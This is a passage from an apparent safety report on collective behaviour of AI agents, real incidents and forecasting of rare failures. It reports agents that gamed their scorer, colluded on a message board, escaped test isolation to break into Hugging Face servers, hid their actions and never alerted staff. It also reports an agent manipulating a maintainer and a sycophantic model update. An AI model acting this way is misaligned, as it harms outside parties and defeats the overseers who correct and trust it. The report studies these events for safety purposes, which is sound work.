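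The number of agents can change the outcome in this game too. In *Group Size Effects and Collective Misalignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that small groups of agents running on Llama 3.1 70B agreed on a word from the pair "young" and "old", but populations above a critical size stayed permanently divided. A developer who tested only small groups would have predicted that larger ones would agree too.

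### What could explain the difference

The choice of model is a likely explanation for the disagreement between the two main studies, because their results differ less for Llama 3.1 8B than for agents in general. De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that it followed the majority less strongly than the larger models and had fewer opinion pairs with two stable states. On the gender question, Llama groups always returned to their earlier state, while Gemma groups could get stuck.

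Magistrali and Shani wanted to test other models, but versions of Qwen, Phi and Gemma dismissed most of the alerts either almost never or almost always, which left too little variation to measure. They therefore tested only one model, which gives graded answers. The study does not cover models that switch abruptly, which may be the most likely to have two stable states.

A short memory cannot be the whole explanation for why the security agents recovered. The agents in the naming game follow almost the same rules, meeting in pairs, remembering five encounters and scoring points for matching, yet they form conventions that last.

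How much of the group each agent sees could matter near the boundary. Suppose agents have no bias and β is 1.2. If each agent sees the whole group, the steepest slope is 1.2 and there are two stable states. If each sees only five agents chosen at random, and reacts to four out of five as it would to 40 out of 50, chance differences between the samples reduce the steepest slope to about 0.99, which leaves only one stable state. With β at 2, the same sampling reduces the slope only to about 1.3, so the group could still tip.

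Letting agents see one another's reasons did not have a consistent effect. With three committed agents among 12, dismissal of the missing-line alert rose by 21 percentage points when the ordinary agents' reasons were hidden and fell by two when they were visible. In a later test with the complete-record alert and six committed agents, the attack again had less effect when reasons were visible, raising dismissal by three points instead of 14. But even without an attack, the groups with visible reasons dismissed the alert more often, 62% of the time against 56%, so they started closer to the alarm level.

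The two studies also differ in how random the models' answers were. Magistrali and Shani used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's choices more varied than the 0.2 used in the other study. They calculate that at 0.2 their bound on the slope would rise from 0.904 to 1.19, which would allow a second stable state but not prove that one exists, but they did not run groups at that setting. De Marzo and colleagues found little change between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, though they tested different models.

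The tasks also differ. The security agents were rewarded for matching, which should have made them more conformist, so the reward can't explain why they recovered. The written evidence might explain it, because each security agent read a description of the alert every time it chose, while the agents in the opinion study saw only two short labels and a list of names. Facts can act like a strong bias, which removes the second state. When an alert came with an explicit rule against dismissing it, ordinary agents dismissed it about 1% of the time, and six committed agents with persuasive arguments raised that only to about 5%.

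The model and the task therefore seem to be the most likely explanations, with visibility and randomness deciding close cases. If so, populations of agents would be most likely to tip where there is little evidence and the rules give little guidance, and least likely to tip where agents can check the facts themselves.

### A simulated market that collapses at a lower share as it grows

*WolfSociety* tests a different kind of threshold, which depends on the number of agents. In its main scenario, harmful agents buy a thinly traded asset, promote it over a social network and sell it to the agents they have persuaded. The researchers varied the size of the market and the share of harmful agents, with 12 runs of 30 simulated days per setting, to find the share at which the chance of collapse reaches 50%.

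| Agents in the market | Harmful share at even odds of collapse | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 5 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

It took about nine times as many harmful agents to collapse a market 20 times as large, so the same number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger market, but the same share could do more. A regulator who tested a market of 100 agents and limited harmful agents to 4% would have set the limit well above the share at which a market of 2,000 agents was as likely as not to collapse.

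The collapse appears sudden partly because of how the researchers defined it. They counted a market as collapsed if, on the same day, the spread of harmful messages and the disruption to either prices or liquidity (how easily agents can trade) both passed cutoffs they had chosen. The severity of the disruption itself rises smoothly. With cutoffs 10% stricter, markets of more than 500 agents no longer reached a 50% chance of collapse within the range tested, though the downward trend held with looser cutoffs. The figure for 2,000 agents is also the highest share that the researchers tried at that size.

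*WolfSociety* is also weak evidence about language models. At most ten agents in the main runs used a language model, and the rest followed coded rules. A version with no language models showed a similar decline, from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3.0% at 1,000, although the trend is uncertain because there were few runs. The pattern seems to come from the design of the market and its network.

Conformity had little effect in the market study, unlike in the opinion study. Making agents follow social information more closely barely moved the point of collapse, but doubling their average number of contacts lowered it by 1.7 percentage points. Spread from agent to agent was essential. When harmful messages could travel only one step from their source, the chance of collapse never reached 50% in the range tested. No run tested whether the market would recover if the harmful agents were removed partway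 through, so the study shows a threshold that depends on size but does not show a tipping point.

### Agents that change with experience

An agent's behaviour can also change because of its own history. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents that learn from experience can abruptly abandon the behaviour their developers trained into them. The model stays the same, but the agent's record of past actions and rewards is added to its prompt.

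In their single-agent test, a software tool cost more to use than plain reasoning but helped with hard maths problems. The researchers gave agents between zero and five easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then tested them on hard ones. Use of the tool on hard problems fell as the number of easy problems rose:

| Model | 0 easy problems | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
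| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 53% | 38% | 32% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to use the tool (GRPO method) | 57% | 41% | 32% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 48% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 47% |

This decline is worrying because a handful of easy problems lowered tool use by more than training had raised it. But tool use seems to have fallen over several steps, with no sudden drop shared across the models. The researchers also didn't follow the easy problems with hard ones to see whether agents went back to the tool, so the evidence is too weak to call this tipping.

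The same paper describes a game in which eight agents benefit from colluding only if enough of them join in. Collusion spread over three rounds when the threshold was two or four colluders, but often fell to nearly nothing when it was six or eight. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The agents clearly learned from one another's success, but the game shows only that they can find a threshold already built into the payoffs.

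Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested whether a change in group behavior would reverse once its cause was removed, and found that it reversed only partly. Teams of five agents discussed whether to cooperate with another team or betray it, then voted. Ordinary teams cooperated 24.8% of the time. Teams with three members specially trained to argue for cooperation did so 100% of the time. When the researchers replaced those three with ordinary agents, cooperation fell only to 82.5%.

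This could be hysteresis, or a slow return that the test was too short to follow. Each team could also still see the result of the previous round, so the newcomers may have continued what was working. Discussion clearly mattered, because trained agents that could vote but not argue had much less effect. Persuasion also worked in the harmful direction, as one agent trained to argue for betrayal cut cooperation from 62% to 13% in a team running on Llama 3.1 8B. Groups running on the same model had recovered in the security task, so it is harder to treat Llama's resistance as a fixed property of the model.

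### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test, which requires no attack, would be to start some groups with every agent dismissing an alert and others with every agent escalating it, fill the agents' memories to match, and then leave the groups alone. If all the groups end up with the same level of escalation, there is one stable state, but if the two sets of groups remain different for hundreds of rounds, there are two stable states.

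To find out why the earlier results differ, a study could run Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B on both the opinion task and the security task. In half the groups, agents would see everyone's latest choice, and in the other half, only their own last five encounters. Each version would need runs at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7. If Gemma groups stay apart on both tasks and Llama groups never do, the difference comes from the model. If both models stay apart only on the opinion task, the written evidence probably protects the security agents.

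Comparing groups of different sizes would help show whether a stuck group is in a second stable state or has just had a run of bad luck. If there are two stable states, a few agents changing their answers by chance can move a small group from one to the other. This should be extremely rare in a group of 400, so larger groups should stay stuck for much longer. If there is only one stable state, a group of 400 should recover in about the same time as a group of 50.

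The researchers should also measure the slope of the agents' response in advance and publish a prediction for each version. They would need to show agents the full range of majorities, including ones that rarely arise without an attack. Then they could add committed agents a few at a time, letting the group settle at each level, and remove them just as slowly without adding new agents. A slope safely below 1 predicts that the group will retrace its path. If a group with such a slope stayed tipped, the forecasting method would be unsafe to rely on.

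Even this experiment could not test the critical population in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where successful agents launch more agents, because its groups would have a fixed size. It would also measure only choices between two options, while deployed agents write code, move money and check their work against real-world results.

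## What real incidents show

Three incidents left records detailed enough to compare with the rival explanations: a stock market crash in 2010, a ChatGPT update in 2025, and an attack in July 2026 by agents that OpenAI was testing. Only the third involved AI agents. The trading programs in the 2010 crash followed simple rules, and the ChatGPT update changed how a chatbot talked to people.

### The flash crash

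On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell nearly 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close. It regained roughly two-thirds of that loss before the market closed. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Buyers had been withdrawing all day amid worries about European debt. In the E-mini, a heavily traded contract on the future value of US shares, standing offers to buy fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30 pm. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

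That rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-speed trading firms then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. On the day, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's systems then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover.

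This looks like accumulative risk that built up within a single day. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell this much, but on 6 May its program finished in about 20 minutes, in a market that had already lost half its capacity to absorb the sale. However, the crash did not leave the market in a new stable state, since a five-second pause was enough to break the loop.

Tests of the individual trading programs would probably have missed the danger. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the high-speed firms traded the same way when prices collapsed as they had earlier. As in Granovetter's crowds, the group produced a completely different result even though its members behaved much as usual.

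Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have seen the Flash Crash coming. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading is, had become unusually high at least an hour earlier. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that the measure peaked only after prices had fallen. The trigger is also in dispute. US prosecutors later argued that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016.

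### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it came to release an overly flattering version of its model. Its standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

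The problem built up during training, where OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

The flattery was common, so a steady, rare failure rate does not explain this case. Running the same tests a thousand more times would not have revealed the problem, and the user trial was misleading because the fault made the model more popular. The change seemed sudden because one update reached everyone within days. Testers had partly noticed the problem, so OpenAI could have caught it by measuring what bothered them. The episode is weak evidence about slower harms, such as users gradually losing confidence in their own judgement, because OpenAI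 withdrew the update before such harms could appear.

### What came before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, run their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

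The attack followed two months of smaller incidents:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, and the notes |
| 27 June | Some probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
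| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared service | Staff found a break-in, replaced the service and erased the notes |
| 8 July | New agents started a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Some broke into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face |

Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. When agents could not use the tools they were supposed to, they sometimes exploited their surroundings and were rewarded for finishing the task, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new model to be highly persistent, and this model was later responsible for most of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the model could read messages that earlier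 agents had left.

About six weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI had seen agents passing notes, and an alert pointed to the same behaviour two weeks before the breach. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

### Five days in July

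Most of the detailed account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning.

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board.

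On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of the impossible tasks posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. But their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they got their answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers they had.

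On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. Early the next day, it found a way to read private files on the company's servers, and another agent confirmed the method. About 20% of the agents active on the board had been taking part in the attack, but that share quickly rose to more than 90%.

When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI did not know of its own role in the attack. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. It discovered its role on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

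The agents had made little effort to hide from people. They often reasoned openly about fooling the scorer and getting past automated security, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving humans. A person reading their reasoning in June could have learned a lot. In a treacherous turn, by contrast, a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

### Contact between agents, or more agents

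The attack might have grown because the agents crossed a threshold once they could communicate, or because OpenAI kept launching more of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, gives an account closer to the first explanation. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) describes a culture of "emergent cooperation" that let the agents act as a swarm and change their own goals.

Communication alone was not enough to cause an attack on this scale. Agents had been passing notes since May without one. On 8 July another board opened about five hours before the main one, and far fewer agents used it.

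The number of participants also seems to have depended largely on how many agents OpenAI launched. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted, but only 23 more did in the next three. If agents had been recruiting others in proportion to their numbers, the second group should have been larger than the first. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. The earlier agents did not create the new ones, so this was not the self-sustaining growth in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

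However, new launches don't explain why the share of active agents that were attacking changed. Adding agents to a group in which 20% attack would leave the share at 20%, unless the newcomers behaved differently or something changed for everyone. In this case, the board carried news of a method that worked, which changed the situation for everyone.

The agents' stated reasons suggest that the news mattered more than pressure to conform. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Some did mention what other agents were doing, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing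 it. We should continue." The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

A simple calculation shows how shared news could produce a large attack without a critical mass. Suppose each of n agents has a probability p of making the key discovery, and every agent that hears of it joins in. Then:

expected attackers if agents are isolated = n × p

expected attackers if agents share discoveries = n × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

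If p is one in 1,000, this gives:

| Agents | Expected attackers if isolated | Expected attackers if sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 |

Going from 100 agents to 1,000 multiplies the expected number of attackers by ten if the agents are isolated and by about 66 if they share what they discover. A company that tested 100 connected agents would see no attack about 90% of the time, but with 1,000 it would have a 63% chance of seeing all of them attack. Sharing spreads one agent's rare discovery to all the others, so the risk can grow this much without a tipping point and without any agent becoming more likely to make the discovery itself.

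This account fits the July records better than either reading alone, although it leaves out cooperation. The agent that found the credentials was responding to another agent's request, so contact between agents probably made the discovery itself more likely. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

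Coordination also failed at times. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. The group also spent days trying to defeat a check that apparently did not exist. Clark's claim that AI systems are much better at coordinating than humans seems too strong in this case.

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Activity then dropped sharply, as would be expected if it depended on a supply of running agents. But this was not a clean test of whether a smaller group could have kept going, because the attack's main coordinators stopped at the same moment and the attack had yielded little that helped with the scorer.

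Erasing the messages did not solve the problem either. OpenAI wiped the earlier board on 6 July, but agents were communicating again within a day of the new runs starting. The new runs still had the impossible tasks, a shared service and a model trained while earlier boards existed. Messages could also remain after the agents that wrote them were gone. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the main board and adopted some of its practices.

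The investigators analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made errors and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The published investigations don't include a comparison run with the same tasks and models but no contact between agents. Such a run would show most directly how much the message board mattered.

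### Whether this was the last warning

After the investigation, Cotra argued in a personal essay that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. The attack involved more than 1,000 agents, which worked together for days and tried to hide what they had done. Cotra felt that it was more than halfway from those earlier cases to an AI takeover, though nobody has a way to measure this.

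She argued that another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Such agents could then corrupt the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. The July agents left plenty of evidence because they were mostly trying to fool a scorer. Later ones might try to fool people, and companies might play down what they find, so the next serious case could go unseen.

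Others object to calling the agents rogue. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said an agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier caused by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test.

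The critics are right that the records show no wish to harm Hugging Face, but the records don't show innocent confusion either. Transcripts released to investigators show agents writing that the attack was outside their task and then continuing. This counts against the suggestion in Fortune's July article, published before the transcripts were released, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of these agents did so.

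Cotra's warning could come true without malice if agents keep breaking rules to reach their goals while getting better at hiding it. The weakest part is the word "last", because it is right only if concealment improves faster than detection. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company built this monitoring knowing what the attack looked like.

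*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that people ignored nearly all of the many warnings in the nine months before these incidents. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful operations. OpenAI's handling of the June alert supports this argument on a smaller scale, because the people who received that clear warning let the test continue.

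### More incidents, or more reports

Many other cases came to light after July. Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had confirmed its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). The UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute had never seen an agent aim this kind of manipulation at real people.

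Some of these incidents had the same cause, so the list may make the rise look more sudden than it was. Meta's case and three of Anthropic's came from one mistake by Irregular, a contractor that gave models internet access during tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Someone could reasonably count these as four incidents or as one.

Publication dates can also mislead readers about when an incident began. In early September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts had begun in mid-May, before the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known about the case for weeks and chose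 not to publish it because it was similar to others it had shared. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported signs of the agents' activity on more outside websites, including one at Vanderbilt University.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A chart by publication date would show a surge in late summer and autumn, even though most of the cases happened before the Hugging Face attack. The apparent fall after June does not prove that agents improved, because OpenAI may not have found or published the later cases yet.

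Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover these events. Developers therefore had a lot of freedom to decide what to disclose. METR took the 24 cases in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from public sources, with 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the companies by these counts would penalize Anthropic for publishing more.

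Independent databases are recording more AI incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 108 records from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton's next roundup reports 109 for February to April, and the August roundup reports 148 for May to July, 36% more than in the previous three months. Editors added the records in these periods, but some of the events happened much earlier. The database covers all kinds of AI, so the figures are not limited to incidents with agents.

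Use on OpenRouter grew much faster than recorded incidents, doubling every nine weeks, or rising about 2.7-fold in three months. If AI use as a whole had grown at that rate, recorded incidents per unit of use would have halved between the last two periods. That could mean that AI became safer, or that volunteers and journalists could not keep up with the incidents. The OECD, which tracks AI incidents through news articles, similarly notes that incidents have received more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

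Distinguishing worse behaviour from better reporting requires applying the same search to old and new records. OpenAI did this for training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure also increased. These results come from one company's training runs, so they cannot show what happened across the industry. They do show a real change in behaviour that began before the public disclosures, and a simple count of messages between agents would not have revealed it.

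## Forecasting failures at scale from small tests

The 3/n rule from the arithmetic of rare failures puts a ceiling on the failure rate of an agent that has passed n independent tests. The 3 is a rounded value of ln(20), which comes from finding the rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail up to 3,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day. To lower that upper limit to three failures a day, it would have to pass a million tests without a failure.

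For a task with several stages, the ceiling also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent at each stage ten times, and it fails all 40 tests. Suppose it is no better at any stage after release. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single stages. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they can be that confident for only ten attempts. Agents often save their work as they go, so ten may be the more realistic figure.

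### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

A clean record gives only a ceiling because each test ends in a yes or a no. A model might answer one harmful request properly 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999,999 times in a billion, and a tester who tried each request once would probably see no difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that hidden difference to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. Their method has five steps:

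1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces a specified unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. Testers can sample many answers to the same query, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Convert each probability p into an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p). Riskier queries get higher scores, and the scale keeps very small probabilities from bunching together near zero.
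3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, belongs to roughly a one-in-1,000 query.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rarity against the score.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

In symbols, let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The fitted line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b. The score that only one query in n exceeds is the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, so:

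ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this plot.

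Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, roughly a one-in-100 query, has an elicitation probability of 1 in 163,000, and the riskiest has 1 in 8,100. (These numbers are invented, and a real fit would use all ten.) The values of −ln p are 12 and 9, so queries that are ten times as rare have a value of −ln p that is a quarter smaller. The line has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −24.5, and extending it gives:

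| Number of queries | −ln p | Elicitation score | Chance of failure for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | −2.48 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −2.20 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | −1.91 | 1 in 850 |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | −1.62 | 1 in 160 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | −1.33 | 1 in 45 |

Jones and colleagues call the last column the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n queries fails when the model answers each of them once:

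aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the line in the example holds for every query, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 9%, although even the riskiest query has only a 0.6% chance of failing. The average query fails slightly less than once in a million times. If a test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, had found no failures, it would still have left open the possibility of 300 failures in 100,000 queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 0.09 failures, which is much more useful provided that the line continues.

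### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, could lead it to choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. These actions involved the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

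For comparison, they used a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve. Typical queries strongly influence this fit, while the tail method uses only the ten riskiest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
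| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a company deciding whether it can cope with the failures. But the true probabilities ranged over dozens of orders of magnitude, and forecasts improved with larger tests. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

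The probability that a model would choose a misaligned action was easier to forecast. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Forecasts matter most on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. On those questions the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points.

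These forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, from hundreds of queries to hundreds of thousands. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating twice as far, and the result would be expensive to check. Most of the experiments on dangerous substances also measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

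### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The tail method needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by sampling takes a lot of samples. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began work on this problem under the name low-probability estimation. It tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a small language model produce a particular token, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have found no instances of the token.

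ARC's best results came from importance sampling, which means sampling from a different source where failures are common, then correcting for how much more common they are there. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, extended this to whole answers. They made an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. For each harmful answer x that the unsafe version gives, they calculate a weight:

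weight of x = (chance that the original model writes x) / (chance that the unsafe version writes x)

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a failure rate of one in 10,000. If 500 answers were sampled from the original model instead, there would be about a 95% chance that none were harmful.

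Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that single answers can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri describe a method for estimating how often a model complies with a harmful request, using up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They blend the word probabilities of a model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often various blends comply, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. The trend was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They test only this one small model, and they measure how well the method separates requests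 the model would sometimes answer from those it would almost never answer, which is less demanding than estimating the rate accurately.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares estimated failure rates with directly measured ones. In one example, a model is trained to avoid a security flaw when it writes code that compares passwords or other secrets. Two thousand samples usually contain no failures either before or after the training, so they cannot show whether it helped. The researchers reverse the effect of the training and keep going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures become common. They then work back to estimate the rates before and after the training. With about 1,000 labelled samples, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a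 factor of three of the directly measured rates.

These savings depend on having a less safe version of the model that fails in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off for longer code, where failures took several forms and the altered model did not always reproduce them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model and devoting more of their samples to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

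### When the test misses a rare kind of query

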